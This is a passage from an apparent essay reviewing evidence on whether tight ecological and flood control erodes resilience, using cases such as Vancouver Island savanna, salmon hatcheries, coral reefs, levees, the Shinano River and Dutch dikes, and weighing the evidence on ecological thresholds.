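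The manager's knowledge also affects the size of the safe operating space. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2018), in *How does knowledge infrastructure mobilization influence the safe operating space*, modelled a regulator who charges fishers a fee to discourage overfishing. They counted a condition as safe only if the stock would survive and the fishers would earn a minimum income. Fishing effort responds slowly to the fee, so charging the maximum from the start could push the stock to a dangerously low level later. A regulator who waited and raised the fee at the right moment did better. Errors in the regulator's knowledge often shrank the safe operating space, but sometimes enlarged it by making the regulator more cautious.

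In a related model, Anderies, Mathias and Janssen (2019) found a small safe operating space that existed under any policy the regulator used, and a larger one that depended on choosing the right policy. A manager who stays within the small space gives up some yield but remains safe even if the policy is wrong. Getting the higher yields of the larger space requires understanding the system well enough to choose the right policy.

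Past stability is a poor guide to where these boundaries lie. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) models a society that depends on a forest and its species. After the society destroys part of their habitat, the species die out slowly, so the harm comes long after the destruction. In some simulations, the system appeared to recover from the initial damage before it collapsed.

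## Species diversity that matters only after a shock

An ecosystem can also lose species under steady conditions, and the loss may have no visible effect until a shock arrives. Suppose one grass produces nine-tenths of the hay in a meadow and a few scattered herbs produce the rest. Occasional fires used to set the grass back and give the herbs room. If the fires stop, the grass slowly shades out the herbs and takes over their space, so the hay crop stays the same or grows. When a fire eventually kills most of the grass, no herbs are left to cover the bare soil, and shrubs move in.

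Functional redundancy means that several species do the same job, such as covering the soil, so the ecosystem can lose one with little effect. Response diversity means that species doing the same job react differently to the same change. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* explains that resilience is low when all the species in such a group respond alike. For example, ten grasses that all die in the same drought protect a meadow no better than one would. Groups like this may be uncommon, since *The Evolution of Functionally Redundant Species* argues that species with almost the same diet typically still differ in the stresses they can tolerate.

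In many early experiments, adding species improved an ecosystem's functioning less and less, which suggested that it could lose many species before anyone detected a change under current conditions. Eisenhauer and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, warned that calling species "redundant" makes them sound expendable, and they preferred the term "functional similarity". Fischer and de Bello (2023), in *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy*, replied that redundancy is a real dimension of biodiversity and may help ecosystems absorb disturbances. An experiment under steady conditions cannot test whether it does, because the benefit would appear only when conditions change.

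### A savanna after 150 years without fire

Andrew MacDougall and colleagues (2013) came close to a direct test in *Diversity loss with persistent human disturbance increases vulnerability to ecosystem collapse*. They worked in an oak savanna on Vancouver Island, Canada, where scattered oaks grow above grasses and wildflowers. Indigenous people had regularly burned such savannas, partly to encourage camas, a plant with edible bulbs. The fires stopped around the mid-1800s, and introduced European grasses now dominate much of the ground.

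The researchers followed 80 one-metre plots for ten years. They burned 20 plots every year, burned another 20 for five years and left the other 40 unburned. Without fire, the plots with few species were more productive than the species-rich ones and grew more steadily from year to year. They also resisted invasion by other plants. A manager who measured only these things would have had no reason to want more species.

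Fire reversed the ranking. The species-poor plots collapsed within one season, and woody plants invaded them. Plots rich in native species remained grassland, because rare plants that had contributed little before the fire multiplied afterwards and filled the gaps. In an earlier experiment, MacDougall and Roy Turkington (2005) had found that the dominant European grasses held back woody plants, so the species-poor plots depended on a few grasses to keep woody plants out, which the native plants could also do.

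The experiment supports premises 3 and 4 of Holling and Meffe's argument, that control improves the output while the ecosystem loses resilience without anyone noticing. But it took place at a single site, and the researchers observed the diversity of each plot instead of assigning it. Differences in soil, for example, may have affected both where native species survived and how the plots responded to fire. The experiment also doesn't show that fire suppression alone caused the loss of species, since European grasses arrived and the balance of predators and grazing animals changed over the same period. Finally, the shock was fire, the same disturbance that people had suppressed, and a drought might have ranked the plots differently.

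Forest Isbell and colleagues (2015) combined 46 grassland experiments in which researchers set the number of species in each plot, in *Biodiversity increases the resistance of ecosystem productivity to climate extremes*. During unusually wet or dry periods, growth changed by about 50 per cent in plots with one or two species and by about 25 per cent in plots with 16 to 32. A year later, both kinds of plot had often recovered fully. These experiments are better evidence that diversity itself protects growth, but only the savanna plots shifted towards a different kind of vegetation.

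Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) measured response diversity directly in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*. They used 15 years of records on 150 German grasslands to work out how 96 plant species respond to more intensive mowing, grazing and fertilising. Of these, 47 became more common, 39 declined and 10 showed no consistent trend. The researchers then cut turf from 39 of the grasslands for a garden experiment, in which they divided each piece into quarters and gave the quarters different combinations of mowing and fertiliser.

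Two years later, the greenness of turf with more response diversity, an indicator of plant growth, had changed less. This turf had also lost more species without gaining new ones to replace them, apparently because species suited to the new conditions took over from the others. More intensive use reduced response diversity, so a grassland that adapts well to one change may have fewer ways to adapt to the next. Response diversity rose again where the treatment was less intensive than the turf's previous use.

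### Many salmon populations, one catch

Differences among populations of the same species can also protect against losses. Salmon usually return to breed in the river where they hatched, so populations adapt to local conditions and have good and bad years at different times. The total catch therefore varies less than the catch from any one population. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, after the way investors spread money across many assets.

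Suppose that n populations have the same average size and the same variability, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Variability here means the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The variability of the total, as a fraction of that of a single population, is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The total of nine independent populations is only a third as variable as each one. If the correlation between populations is 0.2, the total is 54 per cent as variable, and if the correlation is 0.7, it is 86 per cent as variable. Having many populations therefore gives little protection if they rise and fall together.

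Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, measured the effect in Bristol Bay, Alaska, using more than 50 years of data on sockeye salmon. The total return would have varied 2.2 times as much if the bay had one population instead of several hundred. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that managers can expect to close the fishery once every 20 or 30 years, and that closures would be ten times as frequent with a single population.

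Carlson and Satterthwaite (2011) point out in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex* that adding up quantities that are not perfectly correlated inevitably smooths out some of their variation. A portfolio effect is therefore expected, but a change in its strength can be informative. Diversity can also be a disadvantage in the short term. In *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that greater diversity of life histories in nine Bristol Bay populations was associated with slower population growth over one or two generations and faster growth over longer periods.

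### Hatcheries and synchronised rivers

Hatcheries are one of Holling and Meffe's examples of command and control. Meffe's *Techno-Arrogance and Halfway Technologies* (1992) had already criticised them as a flawed technological attempt to restore salmon fisheries. The best evidence that hatcheries weaken the portfolio effect comes from California's Central Valley, where dams cut Chinook salmon off from many of their old breeding grounds and agencies built five hatcheries to compensate.

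The hatcheries truck many of their young fish to the San Francisco estuary to spare them the dangerous journey downriver. Fish that skip the journey are worse at finding their way back. Normally 3 to 5 per cent of salmon stray into other rivers, but for trucked fish the figure can reach 80 per cent. Satterthwaite and Carlson (2015) report in *Weakening portfolio effect strength in a hatchery-supplemented Chinook salmon population complex* that releases into the estuary increased by more than 500 per cent in 1981. In their records, which begin in 1957, the average correlation between the nine rivers rose from about 0.2 at the start to about 0.7 at the end. Even rivers without hatcheries became more synchronised.

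Synchrony did not rise at the same time in the nearby Klamath and Trinity rivers, where hatcheries release nearly all their fish on site. This makes a general change in the ocean a less likely explanation, although the two groups of salmon enter the sea in different places. The main swings in Central Valley salmon numbers also lengthened, from a mix of three-to-four-year and longer cycles to mostly cycles of eight years or more. The models of smoothed yields predict a similar shift. Satterthwaite and Carlson suggest that fairly constant hatchery output weakened the link between the size of one generation and the next, while slow changes in the environment became more important.

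In 2008, managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. By then, more than 90 per cent of the ocean catch came from hatcheries. Poor ocean conditions were the main cause of the collapse, but estuary releases may have made the salmon more sensitive to those conditions by narrowing the range of dates on which young fish entered the sea. Researchers cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a shared collapse also raises the measured correlation between rivers.

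Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90 per cent of Chinook populations in the Snake River basin had become more synchronised over 40 years, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. Hatchery production in the Snake River basin grew over the same period, but so did the number of large dams.

The Skeena River in British Columbia is a harder case for Holling and Meffe. For *Portfolio simplification arising from a century of change in salmon population diversity* (2021), Price, Moore and colleagues extracted DNA from sockeye scales collected since 1913 and worked out which population each fish came from. All the wild populations have declined, and the total number of wild fish has fallen by 69 per cent. But since about 1970, artificial spawning channels at Babine Lake have produced enough fish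 to bring the total number of sockeye, wild and enhanced, back to 99 per cent of its level a century ago. Babine now supplies 91 per cent of all returning sockeye.

| Period | Variability of an average population | Variability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–1923 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1933–1947 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 2010–2017 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The total used to vary half as much as an average population and now varies only 9 per cent less. A river that got 91 per cent of its fish from one population would be only about that much steadier than an average population, even if all its populations were equally variable and independent. Yet the total is no more variable than it was a century ago, perhaps because the channels steady Babine's output. The older data are cruder and may exaggerate the change, but Price and colleagues found the same pattern in population variability when they used only the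 genetic data.

The Skeena's managers may have replaced natural insurance with an artificial substitute that works, or they may have hidden a weakness that a disease outbreak in the channels would expose. Eight years of steady returns don't show which is true. The channels also can't explain the first part of the decline, because the portfolio effect had already weakened by the 1940s.

Some of the harm has already happened. If the commercial fishery depended on wild fish, it would have to close in at least 98 per cent of years, and Indigenous communities upstream have lost much of their food supply. In 1996 the National Academies reported a similar problem with salmon further south, where hatchery production had obscured the loss of wild fish.

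### Hardier corals on damaged reefs

A damaged ecosystem can sometimes withstand a shock better than a healthy one. Côté and Darling (2010) argued this about coral reefs in *Rethinking Ecosystem Resilience in the Face of Climate Change*. Fishing, pollution and sediment tend to kill delicate branching corals first and leave tougher species. If the survivors also tolerate heat, the reef may lose less coral to bleaching, which happens when warm water makes corals expel the algae that feed them. Protecting such a reef from local stresses would bring back the delicate corals and make the reef more vulnerable to heat.

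Côté and Darling cited studies in which marine reserves, where fishing is banned, did not reduce bleaching. In some of these studies, protected reefs lost a larger share of their coral than unprotected ones. But a reef that loses a larger share can still have more coral left. Suppose a heatwave kills 80 per cent of delicate corals and 20 per cent of tough ones. On a protected reef where delicate corals cover 30 per cent of the area and tough ones 10 per cent, total cover falls from 40 to 14 per cent, a loss of nearly two-thirds. On a damaged reef where delicate corals cover 2 per cent and tough ones 10 per cent, it falls from 12 to 8.4 per cent, a loss of less than a third.

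Côté and Darling also distinguished resistance, which is close to ecological resilience, from recovery, which is close to engineering resilience. Protected reefs often recover faster, but heatwaves may soon come too often for recovery to help, so Côté and Darling considered resistance the better goal. They accepted that damage increases resistance only up to a point. Some inshore parts of the Great Barrier Reef that receive polluted runoff appear to bleach at lower temperatures than cleaner offshore reefs.

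Later evidence is mixed. John Bruno, Côté and Lauren Toth (2019) reviewed studies of marine reserves and found little sign that protection helps corals withstand or recover from large disturbances. However, Mary Donovan and colleagues (2021) analysed 223 reef sites around the world and found that more corals died after heatwaves where seaweed or sea urchins were abundant, which suggests that good local management can help.

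Côté and Darling's argument supports the view that removing a regular stress can make an ecosystem less able to withstand a harsher one. Steady grazing had this effect in Holling's African grassland. Their argument also weakens the assumption that an ecosystem with more species, or one closer to its natural state, is always more resilient. The species-rich plots on Vancouver Island contained plants that thrive after fire, but a species-rich reef may contain mostly corals that die in hot water.

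Holling and Meffe's "golden rule" of keeping critical kinds of natural variation should help to preserve species that can cope with shocks that have occurred before, such as the mild fires that suppression removes first. The rule offers much less protection against water hotter than any the reef has experienced.

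## Flood control, dependence and lock-in

Control can also raise losses by changing how people behave (premises 6 and 8 in Holling and Meffe's argument). People invest in the steady output, come to depend on it, and demand more control when it fails. Some of the clearest evidence comes from floodplains. A levee, an earth bank or wall beside a river, stops the small floods that used to come every few years. People then build behind it, so the rare flood that overtops it does more harm than it would have before. The American geographer Gilbert White described this pattern in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), and later researchers called it the levee effect.

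### Probability times value

Suppose that 100 houses stand on a floodplain. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a small flood, which does $20,000 of damage to each house, and a 1 per cent chance of a large one, which does $100,000. The expected loss per year is

0.10 × 100 × $20,000 + 0.01 × 100 × $100,000 = $300,000

A levee that stops only the small floods cuts the expected loss from $300,000 to $100,000. If the number of houses then triples, the expected loss returns to $300,000, and a large flood costs $30 million instead of $10 million. People who feel safe may also stop raising their floors or keeping valuables upstairs. If a large flood then does $150,000 of damage to each house, doubling the number of houses is enough to bring the expected loss back to $300,000.

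The levee also makes residents' experience a worse guide to flood risk. Somebody who lived there for 30 years had a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one flood before the levee was built, but has only a 26 per cent chance with it in place.

The levee may still be worthwhile, because two hundred more families have somewhere to live and they might have faced other dangers elsewhere. It does harm overall if the extra flood losses exceed the value of the extra houses, which is most likely when buyers underestimate the risk or expect somebody else to pay for the damage. Growth behind a levee is therefore only part of the evidence needed to show that the levee has backfired.

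### What happened behind the levees

Levees seem to attract building. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50 per cent compared with areas that had none. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers thousands of US levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. It compares urban growth on protected floodplains with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after each levee was built. On average, growth sped up more on the floodplains after construction. In some counties it slowed instead, and the national effect later reversed, which the researchers attribute to stricter regulation.

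Prices give a clearer result than population. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) follows US neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010, after the Flood Control Act of 1936 began a huge programme of levee building. In one comparison, average house values in protected neighbourhoods had risen by about 15 per cent by 1960, relative to others in the same county. Population there grew for about four decades but was relatively lower by 2000. Ouazad and Kahn also compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the protected areas, and found that the protected side became denser. Part of the rise in house values reflects the price of land, which a flood does not destroy.

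Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies, published up to November 2025, of the levee effect and similar effects of other protective measures, such as insurance. About 70 per cent found conclusive evidence of such an effect, and 5 per cent found it absent or offset. But 43 per cent had measured only the people or property at risk, which the reviewers consider insufficient because residents may still be well prepared. Researchers also tend to study places where they suspect a problem, so the 70 per cent does not show how often levees backfire.

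People living below a dam in Brisbane, Australia, remembered earlier floods, did not feel safe and kept taking precautions. Alessio Domeneghetti and colleagues (2015) found that towns had grown behind the levees along the Po in Italy, but could not establish that the levees had caused this growth.

Since the 1960s, a levee has protected parts of the Jamuna River's west bank in Bangladesh, while the east bank has relied on community efforts. Population density has risen most in the best-protected places, which also had higher death rates in the 2017 floods than less protected places. This comparison covers only two urban and two rural areas, which may differ in other ways.

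Local rules can weaken the levee effect. *A Nationwide Analysis of Community‐Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences* found that Americans built 844,000 homes on floodplains between 2001 and 2019. But more than three-quarters of the jurisdictions studied had made some real effort to avoid building on coasts and riverbanks, according to *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows*, an article from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. A few places, many of them in Florida and Louisiana, accounted for the overall rise in risk.

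Rules can also create a false sense of safety. In ASFPM's *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, the researcher Sanchez explains that development concentrates just outside the zones marked on official flood maps. Owners there do not have to buy flood insurance or construct stronger buildings, even though the flood risk extends beyond the mapped zones.

### Modelling memory and levees

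In *Socio-hydrology* (2013), Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues modelled floods and settlement as parts of one system, an approach they developed further in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015). In their account, people stay away from the river while they remember a flood and move back as the memory fades. Some societies respond to a flood by raising their levees, which makes floods rarer and gives people more time to forget.

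A simplified calculation shows the consequences. Let M be the memory of flooding, which starts at 0.8 after a flood and fades by 6 per cent a year. Suppose that people occupy a share D of the floodplain, where

D = 1/(1 + 5M)

Buildings occupy 20 per cent of the floodplain just after a flood, 32 per cent after 10 years and 85 per cent after 50. Without a levee, a flood every 10 years hits the occupied 32 per cent each time, which adds up to 160 per cent over five floods in 50 years. With a levee that fails only once in 50 years, the single flood hits 85 per cent. The levee roughly halves the total loss, but the one disaster is more than two and a half times as large as any of the smaller ones.

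Later simulations of this kind, compared with data from Bangladesh and Rome, gave a similar result. Societies with levees usually had much lower flood risk than those without, but suffered far greater losses in occasional catastrophes. Societies without levees coped better with environmental and social change. These models assume that people forget floods and move back, so they can show the levee effect's consequences but cannot prove that it exists. Fieldwork along the Jamuna only partly supports the assumption that people leave unprotected land after floods, because many stay and adapt.

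Levees can leave some residents worse off even when they reduce total losses. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a district on the Mississippi where levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

### Building in the bed of the Shinano

Flood protection can also make later floods higher if people build on land that used to carry the water. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, traced this process over a century on the Shinano, Japan's longest river.

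In 1924 the government completed a channel that diverts floodwater to the sea from a point about 60 kilometres upstream of the river's mouth in the city of Niigata. The city then seemed safe enough for the prefecture to fill in about 200 hectares of the river in the 1930s and 1940s. This looked like an excellent investment, since the first 63 hectares cost 3.3 million yen and were worth about 50 million.

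The work narrowed the river from 800 to 273 metres. Engineers designed the new channel to carry 1,530 cubic metres per second, the size of a flood in 1925, although the old one could probably have carried about 4,500. The government had to build a second diversion channel, which it completed in 1972. Floods in 1978, 2004 and 2011 brought between 2,250 and 3,386 cubic metres per second, more than the narrowed river could have carried alone.

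At 2015 prices, the reclaimed land was worth 290 billion yen and had cost 223 billion, a gain of 67 billion. The second channel cost 365 billion. The channel also keeps sediment out of the port and carries extra water from drainage works upstream, so not all of its cost is due to the reclamation. But if a fifth of it is, that share exceeds the gain.

The second channel was nevertheless a very good investment once the city had occupied the riverbed. Ishiwatari and colleagues estimate that it prevented 11.7 trillion yen of damage in the three floods. Each decision seemed reasonable when officials made it, but the early decisions left later officials with little choice. The prefecture had planned to fill in another 109 hectares, and dropped the plan only after an earthquake in 1964 reduced demand for land by the river.

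### A thousand years of Dutch dikes

The Netherlands is evidence that tight control does not have to end in collapse. About a quarter of the country lies below sea level, and more than half would be at risk of flooding without flood defences. The Dutch have built dikes for around a thousand years, and millions of people now live and work behind them.

Drainage has created part of the flood danger. When farmers drain peat, it dries out, shrinks and decomposes, so the ground sinks and needs more drainage. Large areas that were once above sea level now depend on pumps. The height of the land is a slow variable, and good harvests hid its decline for centuries.

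In 1421 a storm flood destroyed a large farming area, much of which became the Biesbosch wetland. In 1953 a North Sea storm broke dikes in the south-west Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that the dikes there were too low. The government responded with the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers that took until 1997 to complete.

This was a demand for more control after a failure, as premise 8 predicts, but no comparable disaster has followed in the seven decades since 1953. One part of the project also became less rigid. Engineers had planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary, with a solid dam. After protests from fishers and environmentalists, they built a barrier with gates that close only in dangerous storms, so the tides still come in.

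In 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. The dikes held, but the scare strengthened support for a different approach, called Room for the River. Engineers lowered floodplains, dug side channels and moved dikes inland to give floodwater more space, instead of relying only on higher dikes. The work covered over 30 places and cost about 2.3 billion euros. At Nijmegen, engineers moved a dike 350 metres inland and dug a new channel. This lowered the highest flood levels by about 35 centimetres, but about 50 households had to leave.

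Room for the River changed the method of flood control more than its aim. It restores some natural variation by letting the river spread over more land, but its purpose was to raise the flow the Rhine can carry without flooding towns from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second. Question of Cities' *Giving rivers room to move* says that such schemes have typically focused on flood protection and missed chances to help wildlife. The Dutch are also still strengthening their dikes, with at least 1,500 kilometres to improve by 2050.

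The levee effect has not made Dutch flood control fail, because the Dutch increase protection as the population and wealth behind the dikes grow. In the example of the 100 houses, a town that triples in size can keep its expected loss at $100,000 by cutting the chance of a large flood from 1 per cent to a third of 1 per cent. Dutch law now sets stricter standards where a flood would do more harm, and requires regular inspections. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, levy their own taxes to maintain the dikes. Premise 5, that success leads an agency to neglect monitoring, fits the years before 1953 better than the present.

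Dutch flood control is becoming more expensive but remains affordable. The national fund for flood protection and water supply spends more than a billion euros a year, well below 1 per cent of national income. The physical outlook is less certain, because the land is still sinking and the sea is rising. If the sea eventually rises faster than the Dutch can adapt, flood control will only have postponed the damage. Even so, centuries of protection will have been worthwhile, and the case is strong evidence against the claim that control always fails. The Dutch depend on their dikes, but they are not locked in unless this form of control is failing.

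### How lock-in develops

Cox treats lock-in as a form of path dependence, in which each step makes the next one in the same direction more likely because switching becomes more expensive. On a floodplain, the process begins with capital that is hard to move. Ouazad and Kahn simulated a levee that protects part of St Louis for only one decade. In the simulation, the levee still affected who lived there more than five decades later, because moving is costly and people want to live where others already do.

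Public protection then encourages more investment in the floodplain. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) imagined a government that would prefer an empty floodplain but would protect any houses built there. People who know this build houses, and the government then builds levees. The government would do better to commit in advance to not protecting the houses, but that promise is hard to believe because protecting them will be the sensible choice once they exist.

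In a simulation by Ouazad and Kahn, a planner who could make a binding commitment built levees and then let them gradually decay, so that people would not count on permanent protection. A planner who could not commit built a much larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain.

On some stretches of the US coast, the federal government no longer pays for infrastructure, disaster aid or flood insurance. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* reports that these areas are less densely developed and that the policy has reduced flood damage, but has also increased building in neighbouring areas.

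Subsidies persist partly because the people who gain from a levee share its costs with others. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the geologist Nicholas Pinter criticises the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, California, saying that developers took the profits while residents and taxpayers bear the long-term risk. He supports levees for existing concentrations of valuable property, such as the city centre.

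Neighbours can lose too, because a levee may push water onto their land. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy) found that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3 to 4 per cent and lower that of homes nearby by 1 to 5 per cent. *Unequal Flood Protection Makes Floods Worse for Some Communities* (Brazeal, 2018) warns that protecting wealthier places can harm poorer ones. Homeowners harmed by a levee may then campaign for another to protect their own land.

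Professional incentives reinforce the pattern, because experts tend to recommend solutions they are trained to provide and may defend them when they fail. In *Ecosystems and managing the dynamics of change*, McGlade and van den Hove contrast two responses to collapsing cod stocks. Canadian officials insisted there was no evidence that fishing on spawning grounds did harm. Norway stopped fishing and paid for more research, and three years later its spawning stock was the largest in 25 years. McGlade had worked as a scientist for the Canadian fisheries department, so this is partly an insider's account. The two stocks lived in different waters, but the contrast suggests that agencies can learn from failure.

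Judging an agency by the damage it prevents can hide the problem. In the example above, the levee prevents $200,000 a year of damage from small floods when there are 100 houses behind it, and $600,000 when there are 300. The agency then seems three times as effective, even though expected losses have returned to their old level.

Federal agencies have estimated that flood defences on the lower Mississippi prevented between $666 billion and $1.27 trillion of damage, for about $15 billion of spending. Even a much smaller benefit would justify the cost, but the estimates are too high if they include damage to property that people would have built elsewhere without the levees.

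A disaster may expose the risk, but it also creates pressure for more of the same control, as when full fire suppression returned after the Los Angeles fires. By the time a disaster happens, abandoning control may be worse than strengthening it, at least in the short term.

### Lock-in without a central authority

Lock-in can arise among thousands of independent decision-makers, as it did with pesticides. Integrated pest management combines monitoring and natural enemies with sparing use of chemicals. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) asked why chemicals remained the main form of pest control despite many claims that this approach was better. They argued that a technology can become more attractive as more people adopt it, until it displaces its rivals, whether or not it is the best one.

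One reason this could happen on farms is that drifting insecticide kills the predatory insects that control pests on neighbouring land. Suppose a farmer who sprays earns 100 whatever the neighbours do, while one who relies on predatory insects earns 70 + 50s, where s is the share of neighbours who have also stopped spraying. A farmer who stops alone earns only 70, but everyone earns 120 if nobody sprays. Stopping is more profitable only once more than 60 per cent of the neighbours have stopped, so the district has two stable states, everyone spraying and nobody spraying, on either side of that threshold.

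Other feedbacks strengthen the reliance on chemicals. Advisers and dealers know the common method best, and companies do more research on products that already sell. Farmers who have sprayed may also have to spray more the next year, because fewer of the pests' natural enemies remain and the surviving pests are more resistant.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) urged caution about claims of lock-in. Past choices may constrain later ones even when nobody at the time could have known of a better option. The officials who narrowed the Shinano, for example, lacked the methods that later engineers used to estimate rare floods. To prove that pesticide lock-in is wasteful, a researcher has to show that the alternative would earn more after the cost of switching.

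The farmers' position supports Cox's point that local and private managers can also become locked in. Farmers may know their land far better than a distant ministry does and still be unable to stop spraying on their own. A central authority can sometimes help by getting everyone to change at once, as Indonesia did when it banned many rice insecticides.

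## Where tight control has lasted

Dutch flood defence has lasted for centuries, so tight control does not always end in collapse. The classic cases of the pathology are not evidence of how often collapse happens, because ecologists chose most of them after control had failed.

Suppose managers hold 1,000 ecosystems to narrow targets and leave 100 similar ones alone. Over a century, 5 per cent of the controlled ecosystems collapse, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Control has halved the risk, but 50 of the 60 collapses followed a long period of control. A researcher who studied only collapses could easily conclude that control had caused them.

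### What a fair test would need

The claim that control eventually fails sets no time limit, so the survival of the Dutch dikes so far cannot disprove it. Ecosystems that nobody controls also collapse eventually. If every ecosystem had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, about 63 per cent would collapse within 100 years and 87 per cent within 200.

A test therefore has to compare collapse rates over a stated period. If control doubled the yearly risk of collapse from 1 to 2 per cent, 45 per cent of controlled ecosystems would collapse within 30 years, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Researchers would need about 90 ecosystems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

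They would also have to measure resilience separately from collapse. If a fishery's collapse is the only evidence that it had lost resilience, the lost resilience cannot explain the collapse. The yeast experiments avoided this problem because the researchers measured the distance to the threshold directly. In *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, Ammar, Puntila-Dodd and colleagues (2025) estimated resilience for a whole ecosystem, the Finnish Archipelago Sea in the northern Baltic. They used a food-web model to calculate how many alternative routes energy can take from one group of species to another, and treated spare routes as a sign of resilience. Such an index can fall long before a collapse, but someone still has to check that it predicts which shocks the ecosystem survives.

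A fair test would select tightly managed ecosystems regardless of what happened to them later, match them with similar ecosystems under looser management, and follow both groups for the same number of years. Cox made the theory easier to test but did not check it against new cases.

Many countries keep similar fisheries records, which makes large comparisons possible. Under a system called catch shares, a government caps the total catch and gives each fisher or company a tradable part of it. Christopher Costello and colleagues (2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with catch shares were about half as likely as the others to be collapsed in 2003. Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) found that regions with less developed management had about three times the fishing pressure and about half the fish abundance of intensively managed regions.

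Richer countries may have both stricter management and other advantages, so management may explain only part of these differences. Many of the strictly managed fisheries also cut their quotas when the stock shrinks, rather than holding the yield fixed. The comparisons are evidence against the idea that less control is safer, but they do not test whether a narrow target lowers resilience.

### How common are thresholds?

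The strict form of premise 4 in Holling and Meffe's argument requires a threshold between two stable states. Hillebrand and colleagues looked for signs of thresholds in 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as fertiliser, warming and fishing (*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, 2020). The measurements came from field experiments and observational studies, which the researchers sorted into 36 groups by type of pressure and response.

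In 23 groups, the response changed as the pressure increased, which can happen with or without a threshold. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight groups, but only three of these fitted the pattern expected when some ecosystems cross a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals in warmer water and microbial respiration after fertilisation. Responses should fall into two separate clusters if ecosystems shift between two stable states, but they did not do so in any group. Most responses grew gradually and varied widely, and even weak pressures sometimes had large effects.

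Pooling data can hide real thresholds. Suppose that ten lakes each switch from clear to turbid water, with algae rising from 10 units to 50, but the first switches at a phosphorus load of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. At a load of 3, three lakes have switched and the average is 22 units. At a load of 4, the average is 26. The average rises by 4 units with each one-unit increase in load, although algae in each lake jump by 40 when it switches.

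A chart of the individual lakes would still show two clusters, one centered on 10 and one on 50, unless the values were too scattered. Weather, depth and measurement error all scatter the values. If the scatter follows a bell curve, two clusters of equal size merge into a single hump once the standard deviation within each reaches 20, half the distance between their centers.

Hillebrand and colleagues found the same problem when they tested their methods on simulated data with known thresholds. Without noise, their three tests together identified the thresholds perfectly, but with moderate noise the test for separate clusters failed. They concluded that managers should stop expecting to find usable thresholds. Ian Donohue, a member of the team, called for abandoning the idea of safe operating spaces in a University of Oldenburg statement, because it suggests that small pressures do no harm.

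Few of the experiments lasted longer than tens of generations of the organisms involved. Holling made a similar objection to Sousa and Connell, arguing that their records were too short to reveal a second stable state. Hillebrand and colleagues answer that nobody can test for thresholds if every failure to find one is blamed on short records. Their synthesis is less useful for judging whether control brings thresholds closer, because it covers added pressures and not the suppression of natural variation.

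In *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade and colleagues (2021) replied that the evidence from individual ecosystems still stands, because pooling data hides thresholds that differ from place to place. They also argued that people become more cautious when they know a threshold may exist, even if nobody can locate it. For example, they cited an experiment in which Colombian fishers avoided a threshold once they knew about it.

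Another of their examples, an experiment on climate negotiations, is weaker support. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) found that groups usually cooperated to avoid a threshold when they knew where it was, but usually crossed it when they did not.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that many studies have documented thresholds, but doubted that a list of such studies shows how common thresholds are, because studies that find none are hard to publish. They also warned that limits tend to become targets. For example, when scientists recommend a range of safe catches, governments tend to set fishing quotas towards the top of it.

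Experiments on single systems avoid the problem of pooling. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed four kinds of experiment that can show whether a system has such states. Researchers can increase a pressure and look for a sudden jump, or disturb a system and see whether it recovers. They can also start similar systems in different conditions and see whether they stay different, or watch whether identical systems diverge by chance.

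Some of the experiments demonstrated alternative stable states, others showed that there were none, and many were inconclusive. A conclusive experiment has to last long enough for new individuals to replace the old ones, which favours small, short-lived organisms. According to a 2010 blog summary of the review, Schröder and colleagues acknowledged that their strict criteria introduced bias, but saw no reason to think that ecosystems of long-lived species lack alternative states.

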